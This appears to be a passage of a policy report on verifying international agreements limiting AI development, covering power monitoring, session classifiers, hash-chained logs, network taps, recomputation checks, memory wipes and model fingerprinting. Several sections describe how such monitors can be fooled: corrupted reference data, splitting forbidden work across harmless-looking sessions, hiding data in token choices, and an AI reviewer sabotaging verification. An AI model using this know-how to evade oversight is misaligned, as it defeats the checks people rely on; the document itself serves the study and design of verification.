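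Kimpson's detector learns only from recordings of permitted work, so the inspector doesn't have to anticipate every disguise. It raises an alarm when three of five successive readings look wrong. If the inspector forgets to record a permitted activity, the detector will usually raise an alarm for nearly as long as that activity runs, so the mistake is obvious. Corrupted recordings are more dangerous. In one test, a little training activity mixed into the recordings made the detector miss an entire training run hidden beside inference. It still flagged over 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training job would have thought it was working.

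Measuring a whole building's power draw is cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this and detected at least 96% of undisguised large runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. But the simulated data center they used as the innocent case also contained four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, so work on that scale counts as normal. Metering a building's power could help enforce a limit on large runs, but would be little use for finding an agent's experiments.

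Even a perfect sensor on every chip would find only the experiments, not the agent's inference between them.

### Training that is mostly inference

Reinforcement learning makes even training harder to tell apart from inference, because the model has to generate new attempts at its tasks after every update to its weights. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports earlier measurements in which generating these attempts took from about 70% to over 90% of training time. In the paper's own measurements, it took 49% and 58%. Developers generate the attempts with the same software they use to serve customers.

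*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) was a project to improve reasoning in Cantonese. In its main reinforcement learning stage, generation took about 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger. That stage used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for three other kinds of training combined.

A developer can also put the two activities on different machines. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small group of machines that updates the weights and a larger group that generates the attempts. A sensor on the larger group would correctly report inference. None of the three chip-level studies lists reinforcement learning among its workloads. The closest test is probably Rahman and Tajdari's, which mixed training with two to twenty times as much inference on the same chip. Their classifier detected 87% of the disguised training without earlier examples of that disguise.

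Network traffic might be more revealing. In the Mellum2 arrangement, the training machines send new weights to the inference machines after every update. For the smaller Cantonese model, a typical step took less than eight minutes. A model that serves customers normally keeps the same weights for much longer, so frequent transfers of a full set of weights would be suspicious. The classification studies did not test this sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

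### What job records add

An accurate log would settle many of these cases. Dean and Larsen want inference jobs to be marked when their output feeds into training, which would identify the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. They class those attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A large total for internal inference could come from any of these, so an inspector needs to see the individual entries.

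Anthropic already does some of this sorting. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research and development is done by AI and how the company allocates its compute.

Job records would not distinguish the power company from the software firm. Both are paying customers, they may use similar numbers of tokens, and both start short training runs. An inspector could look more closely at accounts belonging to known AI laboratories, but a laboratory could work through another firm. The inspector also needs proof that the records are complete, which is a separate technical problem.

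### Classifiers that report only a verdict

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, verifiers would have to see the content of research to tell whether it is restricted. The treaty restricts better methods for training general-purpose AI but encourages research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis. If one AI agent wrote a faster training algorithm for language models and another wrote one for a power company's models, their code might be almost identical, and only their instructions would show which algorithm was meant for language models. The power company's algorithm might also turn out to work just as well on language models.

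Because human inspectors could not read millions of sessions, Scher proposes automated classifiers to examine prompts, tool use and model outputs, and AI reviewers to examine code and experiment logs. An AI reviewer could run inside the developer's systems and report only what matters for compliance, for example that a piece of code implements a new training algorithm, without revealing the algorithm to the inspector. A person would examine the work only if the reviewer's verdict warranted it.

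Many AI companies already screen their traffic for banned uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the screening covers everything would be hard. He also suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored clusters for previously unknown methods. If a secret project discovered an algorithm on a few hidden chips, it might then want to use it on a large, monitored cluster, where the review could expose it.

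Privacy is a serious obstacle. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring every query affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring training runs does not. Inspectors learn less if they receive only a verdict, but a machine still reads everything. If a customer's contract forbids the developer to keep transcripts, the classifier could judge each session as it runs and then discard the text, but nobody could then check a disputed verdict. Scher warns that governments could misuse poorly safeguarded monitoring for political repression.

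People and models can also mislead a classifier by describing forbidden work as something else, or by dividing it among sessions that each look harmless, such as one that speeds up a calculation and another that cleans a dataset. Scher adds that the reviewing AI must be competent, hard to manipulate and not trying to sabotage the verification. A classifier would also have less text to examine if a model could solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

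These methods work best when the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference and found that 15 of them are based on commercial technology, but judged none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

### Ten million sessions a day

If prohibited work is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags. Suppose agents complete 10 million sessions a day, of which 0.1%, or 10,000, are prohibited. A classifier that catches 95% of the prohibited sessions correctly flags 9,500. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 9.99 million, it adds 99,900 false flags. Only about 9% of the 109,400 total flags are then correct. At ten minutes per flag, the inspectorate would need almost 2,300 reviewers working eight hours a day.

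Inspectors can do better by judging groups of sessions. Suppose every project has 20 sessions a day and the prohibited sessions all belong to 500 projects that do nothing else. Inspectors investigate a project only if the classifier flags at least five of its sessions in a day. If the classifier's mistakes are random, fewer than one of the 499,500 ordinary projects would reach five flags on a typical day, while nearly all of the 500 prohibited projects would.

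In practice, false flags would cluster in certain projects, because a customer who builds machine-learning software for a permitted purpose might trigger the classifier day after day. Suppose 1% of ordinary projects are like this and the classifier wrongly flags half of their sessions. These projects would then produce about half of all false flags. The table shows the effect on the inspectors' workload.

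| What inspectors investigate | Real cases | False cases | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged session | 9,500 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Projects with 5 of 20 sessions flagged, random mistakes | 500 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |
| Projects with 5 of 20 sessions flagged, clustered mistakes | 500 | 4,970 | 9% |
| Projects with 15 of 20 sessions flagged, clustered mistakes | 500 | 100 | 83% |
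| Projects with 5 of 20 sessions flagged and a linked language-model experiment, clustered mistakes | 500 | 500 | 50% |

With clustered mistakes and a threshold of five, the share of real cases is no higher than before, although inspectors have about 5,500 projects to examine instead of 109,400 sessions. Raising the threshold to 15 removes most of the false cases, but a project that did prohibited work in only half of its sessions would then usually escape detection.

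The last row uses job records to find projects that also trained a language model, on the assumption that all the prohibited projects did so but only a tenth of the lookalikes did. Grouping by account alone would fail if a violator spread the work over many accounts, so inspectors would also want to group sessions that share code or lead to the same experiment.

Kimpson and colleagues similarly found that the best disguise they tested hid 73% of five-minute power readings, but that they could catch 87% of the disguised runs by combining a day's readings, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. But for 25 of the 200 disguised runs, the evidence did not build up over time, so longer monitoring would not have helped their test catch them.

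A compute cap tolerates errors better than a ban does, because an auditor needs only a total. Suppose 15% of sessions count as capabilities research and all sessions use equal compute. The same classifier would flag 15.1% of sessions. An auditor who mistakenly thought the false-flag rate was 2% instead of 1% would estimate the true share at 14.1%, which is still close. Under the ban in the earlier example, the classifier flags 1.094% of sessions, and an auditor who thought the false-flag rate was 1.1% would conclude that nobody was breaking the rule. Westover and Sheffield's preference for overcounting also suits a cap better, since under a ban each false flag may start an investigation.

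### Allowing only inference

An agreement could avoid many of these judgments by letting monitored chips run only inference. Inspectors would not have to ask what a training run was for or read customers' conversations. The research note *notes on software based compute usage verification* considers such a rule for a list of approved models. It also suggests a simpler arrangement: all the chips sit in a data center in Greenland, and an American and a Chinese technician set up each one together.

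The rule would forbid reinforcement learning too, but enforcing this would require inspectors to find the machines that update the weights. The rule would also stop a hospital from adapting a model to its own scans. Governments would probably want exemptions for such work, and each exemption would again require inspectors to judge what a computation is for. The verification tools are also unfinished. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that governments pausing training now would probably have to switch their data centers off and check compliance with inspectors and satellites.

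An inference-only rule would still allow much of automated research. Agents could study old results, invent training methods and write the code for them. They could also generate training data, and the research note concedes that its case for allowing inference might fail if mass inference produced very good data. Someone could then test the methods on eight hidden chips, or keep them until the agreement ended. Some improvements need no training. Ansari points out that developers increasingly get better results from a model by sampling many answers, letting it reason for longer or giving it tools and memory. Agents could use inference alone to look for better ways to do this.

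To stop that work, an agreement would have to forbid some inference, and inspectors would need evidence about its content. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a single system meant to support both kinds of rule, from separating inference and training to allowing only approved models for permitted uses. The parties might therefore begin with the simpler rule and add content checks later. They could also limit those checks to models capable of doing restricted research, which might exempt most of the ten million sessions if inspectors could confirm which model each chip was running.

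## Making records of AI activity hard to falsify

To find out what an AI agent did, an inspector has to start from records that the inspected company wrote on its own machines. The company could have edited them later, invented them at the time or left something out. The United Nations brief suggests audit trails that are difficult to falsify, possibly using cryptography. Cryptography works well against later edits, but detecting invented entries and omissions also requires access to the machines or their cables.

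### Log entries that depend on one another

A hash function turns any file into a short code, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. In a hash-chained log, the software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the code before it. As a toy example, let each code be the last three digits of seven times the previous code plus the entry's chip-hours:

| Entry | Chip-hours | Calculation | Code |
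|---|---|---|---|
| Customer inference | 310 | 7 × 0 + 310 = 310 | 310 |
| Research run | 96 | 7 × 310 + 96 = 2,266 | 266 |
| Internal inference | 45 | 7 × 266 + 45 = 1,907 | 907 |

The company sends the final code, 907, to the inspector the same evening. If it later lowers the log entry for the research run to 9 chip-hours, the second code becomes 179 and the final code 298, which no longer matches the inspector's copy. This toy formula is easy to beat, since also changing the third entry to 654 chip-hours would bring the final code back to 907. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a matching change with a modern hash function such as SHA-256.

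The inspector needs to trust only the mathematics and their own copy of the hash. The hash reveals almost nothing about the company's file to anyone who cannot guess its contents. But the chain protects only what the company chose to record. If the company originally logged the research run as customer inference, every hash would still be correct.

### Attestation by chips

Inspectors could make log entries harder to falsify by having the chip write them. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. When the chip starts up, it hashes the software it is loading and signs the result, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A valid signature shows that a device with a genuine key reported running that software. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note that some versions of these features are already common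 because they improve cybersecurity. They think on-chip checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error.

However, the signature is reliable only if the chip is secure. Someone might extract the key, or the manufacturer might have built in a hidden way to sign false reports. A Chinese inspector would have to trust Nvidia despite whatever influence the US government has over it, and an American inspector would face the same problem with Huawei. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats any chip made outside the inspector's own country as untrusted, even after an inspection. Inspectors might be able to scan a chip's physical layout and check it against the published design, but Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Chips that turned out to be insecure might have to be replaced.

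### Taps on the cables

Network taps let inspectors collect evidence without trusting the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic as it passes. An auditor can later demand the original data, and if the company supplies anything else, the hashes will not match. Inspectors can retrofit taps to any AI data center, either at its boundary or on its internal links (Cankaya, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*).

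The company will worry that a tap leaks its secrets, and the inspectorate will worry that the company has tampered with it. The system overview proposes a tap that never interprets the content of the traffic and whose circuits are fixed, so nobody can reprogram it. Several such devices from different supply chains would hash the same traffic and check one another's results, so neither side would need to trust a chip made by the other. Both sides would still need guards, cameras and spot inspections to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps, and sensors to detect suspicious radio or sound signals.

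A tap proves that certain data crossed a cable at a certain time, but it cannot show what the machines did between transmissions. The company also has to store the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly. Storing text is easy, since 41 million tokens take up only about 160 megabytes, but a single 400-gigabit link between machines, running at full speed, carries about 4.3 petabytes a day.

### One request from tap to verdict

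Suppose a research agent asks a model to rewrite a training script. In the system overview's design, the tap hashes the request as it enters the cluster and the response as it leaves, and the inspectorate receives only the signed hashes. The company keeps the text and an index of where each request appears in the traffic. The inspectorate can check the traffic against the hashes, so it does not have to trust the index.

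Later, the inspectorate draws a random sample of the hashes that includes this one. The company must then load the request and response into computers with no outside connection. These computers hash the data again to confirm that it is what crossed the cable, then run the declared model on the request and compare the result with the recorded response. The inspector receives only a verdict, in a format both sides agreed on beforehand, and the text never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form.

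The company committed to its records before it knew which ones the inspectorate would choose, so a fairly small sample can be enough. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 500 has a 99.3% chance of including at least one false record. If only 0.1% are false, the chance falls to 39%. But a government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection in every round of sampling, so even rare violations become risky over many rounds.

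Repeating the work takes less compute than doing it the first time, because a model writes its response one token at a time, while a checker can process the finished response all at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that checking is three to five times as fast in practice. Repeating 1% of all requests would therefore take about 0.2% to 0.3% as much compute as the original work.

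The computers that repeat the work are the hardest to trust. They need advanced AI chips to run a frontier model, and at least one side will probably distrust those chips. The design has several different machines repeat the same work and leaves the most sensitive jobs, such as comparing hashes and releasing the verdict, to very simple devices that each side can build for itself.

A cryptographic proof could remove the need for these computers. The company would commit to a model and then prove mathematically that each response came from it. Such proofs have been slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needed 803 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token response would take more than 18 days. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances with a new system, FlashProve, and suggests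 that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. The design in the system overview would switch to such proofs if they become practical.

### Why honest runs differ

A checker that required identical text would often accuse honest companies. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. But adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On an AI chip, the order depends on factors such as the chip type and how many other requests the chip is processing at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a large model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and produced 80 different responses.

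The DiFR method measures how far a response departs from what the checker would have generated. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. If the company records the seed, the number that determines the noise, the checker can reproduce the noise, and only rounding should make an honest company's results differ from the checker's.

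Suppose the checker's totals are 8.31 for "faster", 8.30 for "quicker" and 5.10 for "purple". If the company's response has "quicker" at this position, the gap of 0.01 probably comes from rounding, but rounding does not explain the gap of 3.21 if the word is "purple". The checker then continues from the company's token instead of its own, so one early disagreement does not distort the rest of the comparison. It averages the gaps over many tokens and raises a flag if the average exceeds what honest runs produce on trusted machines.

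Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models, using about a million tokens per setup. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. They measured detection on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, allowing at most 1% false alarms. The method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens when the company secretly used a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits, a common way to save money. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory less precisely, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

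DiFR did worse when the honest runs came from a mix of chip types. For one of the three models, the simplest version could no longer reliably detect a slight increase in the randomness setting. Giving more weight to rare, large gaps fixed this, and so did using the same chips and software as the company. Inspectors therefore have a reason to use the company's type of chip, even though they may not trust it. Software that always adds numbers in the same order can make results identical on a given type of chip, but companies that use several kinds of hardware would still need a statistical test.

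Some methods also compare the model's internal calculations. A variant of DiFR that does this detected the 4-bit model from two tokens. *TOPLOC*, a similar method, made no errors in its developers' tests, although Karvonen and colleagues find that its fixed threshold misses small changes. Both methods can miss falsified records, because a company could write any text it liked, run it through the declared model afterward and submit valid internal data. The check on tokens is better at catching this, because the text also has to fit the random noise.

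The tolerance for honest differences also gives a dishonest operator some room to hide information in the choice of tokens. If the operator could freely choose between two tokens at 2% of positions, 41 million tokens would carry about 100 kilobytes of hidden data, enough for a lot of code. Inspectors could reduce false alarms by using more tokens in each check, but software bugs and failing hardware would still cause some mismatches. The system overview proposes that the parties agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, disclosing more at each stage until they can attribute it to error or malice.

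### Work that never reached the log

Even if every sampled record is correct, the company may have used the machines for other work that it never recorded. Power monitoring can help inspectors find this work. Kimpson measured the current with a coil outside the chip, so inspectors don't have to rely on the chip's own readings. They must still trust the sensor and the reference recordings of permitted work, which a company could corrupt, so inspectors should control the machines while making the recordings.

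Inspectors can then compare the power readings with the recorded jobs. Suppose the readings show that eight chips were busy all day, or 192 chip-hours, and the records explain 180. That leaves about 6% unexplained. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that to substantially slow training by checking inference, inspectors would need at least one of three things:

- proof of work or of memory use that accounts for more than 95% of computation
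- memory wipes every few minutes
- recomputation that cuts the capacity for hidden data below 0.01%

According to the post, no known prototype met any of these thresholds. Accounting for 95% requires more than metering use, because a company might declare that a job takes ten hours, finish it in eight and use the other two for something else. Baker and colleagues consider it an open problem to estimate how efficiently a cluster could run a given job.

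A memory wipe deletes any hidden model or half-finished training run. Anything the machine needs afterward has to come in through the taps, which record it. To prove the wipe happened, the inspector makes the company fill all the machine's memory with specified numbers, then asks for the numbers at random locations. A machine that had kept something else would not have room for all of them. *Memory Wipes*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes a practical way to do this. The inspector sends only a short seed, from which the machine generates the numbers by repeated hashing. Regenerating a missing number takes more hashes than the machine can do before the deadline, so it can answer in time only if it stored the number. In Amodo's test, a processor could do about 40,900 hashes in the one millisecond allowed, and regenerating a missing number required at least 65,536.

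Amodo first used the method on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, and wiped an attached disk and more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory. Based on measurements on a server with H200 chips, it estimates that wiping one tray of newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes without the tray's disks. Including the disks could take more than 24 hours, because they slow down sharply when they receive a lot of data. All the memory and disks must also be full at the same time, or the company being inspected could preserve data by moving it between devices. The wipe requires no trust in the company's hardware, but guards must make sure that nobody unplugs a disk beforehand. Even without the disks, a wipe would take far too long to repeat every few minutes, but less frequent wipes could still disrupt a long training run.

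### Six layers and a shared data center

Because each of these methods can fail, Baker and colleagues propose combining six layers of verification. They based the plan on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Log what each chip runs | Clearest view of a chip's work | Depends on suppliers the other side may distrust |
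| Network taps | Compare traffic between chips with declared work | Can work with existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Check that repeatable jobs add up to the measured total | Can work with existing chips | Needs new sensors and separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Let staff report violations privately | Could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
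| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Collect human, cyber and signals intelligence | One state can do it alone | Outsiders cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues think a full version of any single layer could verify compliance by itself, but they expect that states could get around the first three until research makes substantial progress. Their plan covers only large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips working for several months. An AI agent that tests ideas on eight chips would fall far below that level, so a limit on research would need more detailed accounting than the plan was designed to provide.

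Harack and colleagues, at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose a data center that the parties verify jointly. Each side could check the building and equipment before either put any secrets inside, which would address the problem of who owns the machines that check confidential work. They expect such checks to take a few years of serious effort to develop. Baker and colleagues also call for small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

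The system overview sets targets for a system that engineers are still designing. The added equipment should cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For a company with 100,000 H100s, those limits would be about $310 million and $31 million at 2025 prices. The equipment should also take weeks or months to install and use parts that suppliers already make.

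### The pilots in late 2026

By the second half of 2026, two companies had begun testing parts of such a system on real AI hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded red team tries to defeat the checks. The red team controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

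Amodo's announcement gives no detection rates for either project, so the measurements from memory wipes and from DiFR's original tests are still better guides to performance. Lucid's arrangement may eventually produce more convincing evidence, because a red team can look for whatever the designers overlooked, while Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested ordinary changes to a model, such as those a company might make to save money. Interest in the field is growing. At the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), held in May by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed methods such as recomputation, analog sensors and cryptographic proofs.

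Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into checks on inference alone. She acknowledges that verifying training is arguably harder, but says it would allow some training to continue under an agreement. An inspectorate could check a training run by repeating short stretches of it between saved copies of the weights. Baker and colleagues say the inspectorate would still need tests for code and data designed to fool this check.

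### What an honest log leaves out

Even if these methods give the inspector a complete and truthful record of the agent that rewrote the training script, that record may not include the reason for the work. It contains the request, the response, the model and the time, but a manager might have explained the purpose to a colleague in person. If the agent was told only to make the script use less memory, the same log would fit either a permitted product or a forbidden project. Repeating the request would confirm that the model wrote the script but would not show who wanted it.

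The log also records nothing beyond the last tapped cable. If the agent sends the script to a machine elsewhere, the tap records the transfer, and the inspector can ask where the script went. But the data center's records can be complete and accurate and still not show that an employee memorized the idea and tested it on eight chips at another site.

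## Confirming which model is running and where it came from

An accurate log might show that a model called m5 wrote a training script, but the developer decides which weights that name refers to. Several of the proposed limits depend on the weights themselves. To enforce a waiting period, an inspector needs to know when the developer finished the model. To enforce a capability ceiling, the inspector needs proof that the model doing the research is the one that evaluators tested. Enforcing a list of approved models requires both, because each approval covers a specific version as of a specific date.

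Outsiders currently cannot check which model is running or where it came from. Tang (2026) notes in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* that a laboratory may invite auditors to test a model before release, but no customer can confirm that the tested system is the one they are using. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, whose publishers now normally use reproducible builds, in which every component has a hash. Someone with the source code can rebuild the software and check whether the hashes match. Nobody can cheaply rebuild a frontier model that way, so inspectors have to identify the finished weights and check their history separately.

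### A hash with a date

In the simplest method, the developer hashes the weights and files the result with the inspectorate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A machine that hashes two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes, and the weights would never leave the building.

The filing proves that the weights existed by that day, but not when training ended. A rule can avoid this problem by counting time from the filing. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer may use a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) only for safety testing until a set number of days after an auditor receives its hash. A developer would gain nothing by filing late, and it can't file the hash of a model it hasn't trained yet.

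Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes that developers offer a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor. Developers could therefore never use a model that was too dangerous to release for this work. Anyone could see when the 90 days began, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the company's researchers were using the same weights as the public.

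An inspector cannot tell from a new hash how much the weights have changed. The cause could be a different model, fine-tuning (training the registered model a little further), compression or a change to a single weight. Compression is common and usually harmless, and it is a fixed calculation that can be repeated. The developer could therefore register the procedure, and an inspector could run it on the registered weights to check whether it produces the same compressed file.

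It is harder to show that the chips have loaded the weights the developer registered. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that would run only code both sides had approved. The chip would show that the code and weights in later use matched those evaluated, exposing a developer that had submitted a weaker model for testing. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

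Inspectors who distrust the chips can instead rerun recorded requests through a registered copy of the model and compare the outputs. Tests by Karvonen and colleagues showed that this can expose a secretly compressed model. It should also expose a fine-tuned copy, although light fine-tuning would probably take more tokens to detect. The job log that Dean and Larsen propose identifies the model behind each inference job by name. If it gave the model's hash instead, an auditor could look up the filing date and test the entry by comparing outputs.

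### Traces of a model's origin

Neither method shows whether two different sets of weights are related. For that, inspectors need a fingerprint that survives further training. One such fingerprint comes from the random numbers that software puts into a new model before training begins. These numbers depend on a starting number, called the seed, and on the chip. Training changes them but leaves some trace of them.

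Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026) describes a search for such traces in published weights to learn which chips Chinese developers had used. The search covered about six trillion combinations of seed and layout, looking for starting values that matched the finished model. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, though that result is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, at 95% confidence. Chance alone should produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest evidence for each of the six models identified as using Blackwell, Nvidia's newer chip generation, ranged from 49 to 1,385 standard deviations.

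The same search can show whether one model was built from another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1-Pro has the same seed as its earlier Kimi K3, so Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with additional post-training. Most of the weights in another Moonshot model, K2.7-Code, come from the company's older chips, but a small part matches newer chips.

A shared seed shows that two models began with the same starting values, but not how much the developer trained either one afterward. The inspector also needs access to the weights, and a developer who expected the search could presumably choose starting values to defeat the test. An agreement could make the test easier by requiring developers to declare their seeds, so that inspectors would look for one known set of starting values instead of searching trillions of combinations.

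Developers can also plant a fingerprint by training a model to give an odd answer to a secret question. This may help a company recognize a stolen copy of its model. It is less useful when the company itself is under suspicion, because it knows the question and can train the model to stop giving that answer.

None of these fingerprints would reliably expose distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. The new model starts from its own initial weights, so its final weights need not contain any trace of the old model. The evidence would be in records of what the old model generated and what the new model was trained on.

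| Method | Another model substituted | Fine-tuning | Compression | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Detects it | Detects a change, not its size | Detects a change; inspectors can repeat the procedure | Shows no link |
| Comparing outputs | Detects it if the outputs differ enough | Should detect it, slowly if the change is slight | Detected 4-bit rounding within 300 tokens | Shows no reliable link |
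| Traces of the seed | Detects it if the seeds differ | Can show a common origin | Depends on how much of the trace survives | Shows no link |
| Repeating recorded training | Detects it if the final weights do not match the record | Confirms declared fine-tuning | Not needed | Confirms it if the data record names the source |

### Proving a training history

To show that a model came from declared data and code, a developer would have to keep a record while training it. The record would contain the code, the seed, the order of the data and regular checkpoints, and the developer would file a hash of each during the run. An inspector would choose some stretches of the run at random, load the checkpoint at the start of each, repeat the training and see whether the result came close to the next checkpoint. The inspector would also have to check that the seed reproduces the starting values in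 the first checkpoint, since a developer could otherwise start from a model it had already trained in secret.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, using 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, and saves 1,000 checkpoints, one every 2.4 hours. Suppose also that it used undeclared data in 50 of the stretches between checkpoints. An inspector who repeats ten stretches chosen at random has a 40% chance of including at least one of the 50, and one who repeats 60 has a 96% chance. But repeating a stretch takes as much computing as the original, so 60 stretches would occupy about 1,700 H100s for a hundred days. Scher and Thiergart would repeat the stretches in a data center that all parties trust not to leak the code and data, which they call a tall order.

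The comparison also needs some tolerance for rounding, so an inspector could repeat the right stretch of training and still miss undeclared data that changed the weights by less than that tolerance. Scher points to methods by Choi and colleagues for verifying that particular data went into a model, but says they need more research before inspectors can use them. Even after verifying a dataset, inspectors may find it hard to judge whether the data complies with the agreement. If an agreement limits synthetic data, inspectors could run software that detects AI-written text, or the agreement could specify which models may generate training data.

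### Reviewing runs for undeclared methods

A complete training history would also support the code review that Scher suggests for exposing secret research. Anyone training on a monitored cluster, perhaps above a certain size, would submit all their training code. Reviewers, probably automated to protect trade secrets, would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

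The review depends on a record of what was known when the agreement began. Companies have many unpublished methods, so a developer caught using a new one could claim it was an old trade secret. The parties could prevent this by having each company file hashes of its research code on the first day. A company that later claimed a method was old would have to produce code that matched a filed hash.

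Reviewers also need evidence that the submitted code is the code that ran. They could get it by repeating parts of the run. Even then, they could easily miss some discoveries. A new training algorithm takes at least a few lines of code, but months of secret experiments might yield only a better learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step changes the weights. The reviewers would see an ordinary program with a slightly unusual number in it. A project with enough hidden chips for the large run would not have to submit anything.

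### A new version every week

Registering a model leaves open how to treat later versions of it. Suppose a developer registers version 0 on day 0 under a 60-day waiting period and then releases an update every seven days. Each update scores one point higher on a capability index, and the parties have agreed that five points is a significant gain. Customers get each update immediately. The table shows the newest version that the developer may use for capabilities research.

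| How the rule treats updates | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every update has its own 60 days | Version 0, 60 days old | Version 4, 62 days old | Version 17, 61 days old |
| Updates keep version 0's date | Version 8, 4 days old | Version 12, 6 days old | Version 25, 5 days old |
| An update waits only if it gains five points on the previous version | Version 8, 4 days old | Version 12, 6 days old | Version 25, 5 days old |
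| An update waits once the total gain since the last new model reaches five points | Version 4, 32 days old | Version 4, 62 days old | Version 19, 47 days old |
| Every update restarts the wait for all versions | None | None | None |

If updates keep the original date, the waiting period almost disappears after day 60. By day 180 the researchers are using a model that was released only five days earlier and is 25 points better than the registered one. Comparing each update with the previous version gives the same result, because no single update gains five points. Adding up the gains works better, but the developer would then have reason to dispute the test that put version 5 over the threshold.

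Existing proposals leave this open. Amodei's wording depends on how "significantly" is interpreted. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". A one-point update to the world's best model arguably does that. Lifland's estimates of the delay from a waiting period assume the strict reading, in which every improvement has to wait.

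A workable rule would give every new set of weights its own hash and its own 60-day wait. Inspectors would then compare hashes and dates without having to decide whether an update was significant. The proposal by annawang comes close to this. Once any checkpoint in a model family is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, every checkpoint in that family has to wait from then on. A minimum capability level would exempt small, harmless models. Somebody would still have to judge capability, but only once per family, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty.

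Under this version, continuing to train a checkpoint's own weights, including with reinforcement learning, would not count as using it, but each checkpoint taken from the run would have its own waiting period. The auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage, and a standards body would confirm or revoke the decision.

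The rule should also exempt compressed copies that inspectors can reproduce from a version that has finished its wait. Researchers would still have to work with a known fault for two months while a bug fix waited. The definition by elifland and romeo avoids this delay by also permitting any model no more capable than those the developer trained before the waiting period. But that allowance would bring back the disputes over test scores, so the parties might limit it to fixes that an auditor had examined.

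### Approved models and copy protection

An agreement could go further and let monitored chips run only certain models. Scher considers both a list of permitted models and a list of forbidden ones, and finds that the difficulty of ruling out dangerous abilities favors the permitted list. A permitted list is also better suited to identifying models by their hashes, because it would block any altered model, whereas changing one weight would get a forbidden model past a list of forbidden hashes.

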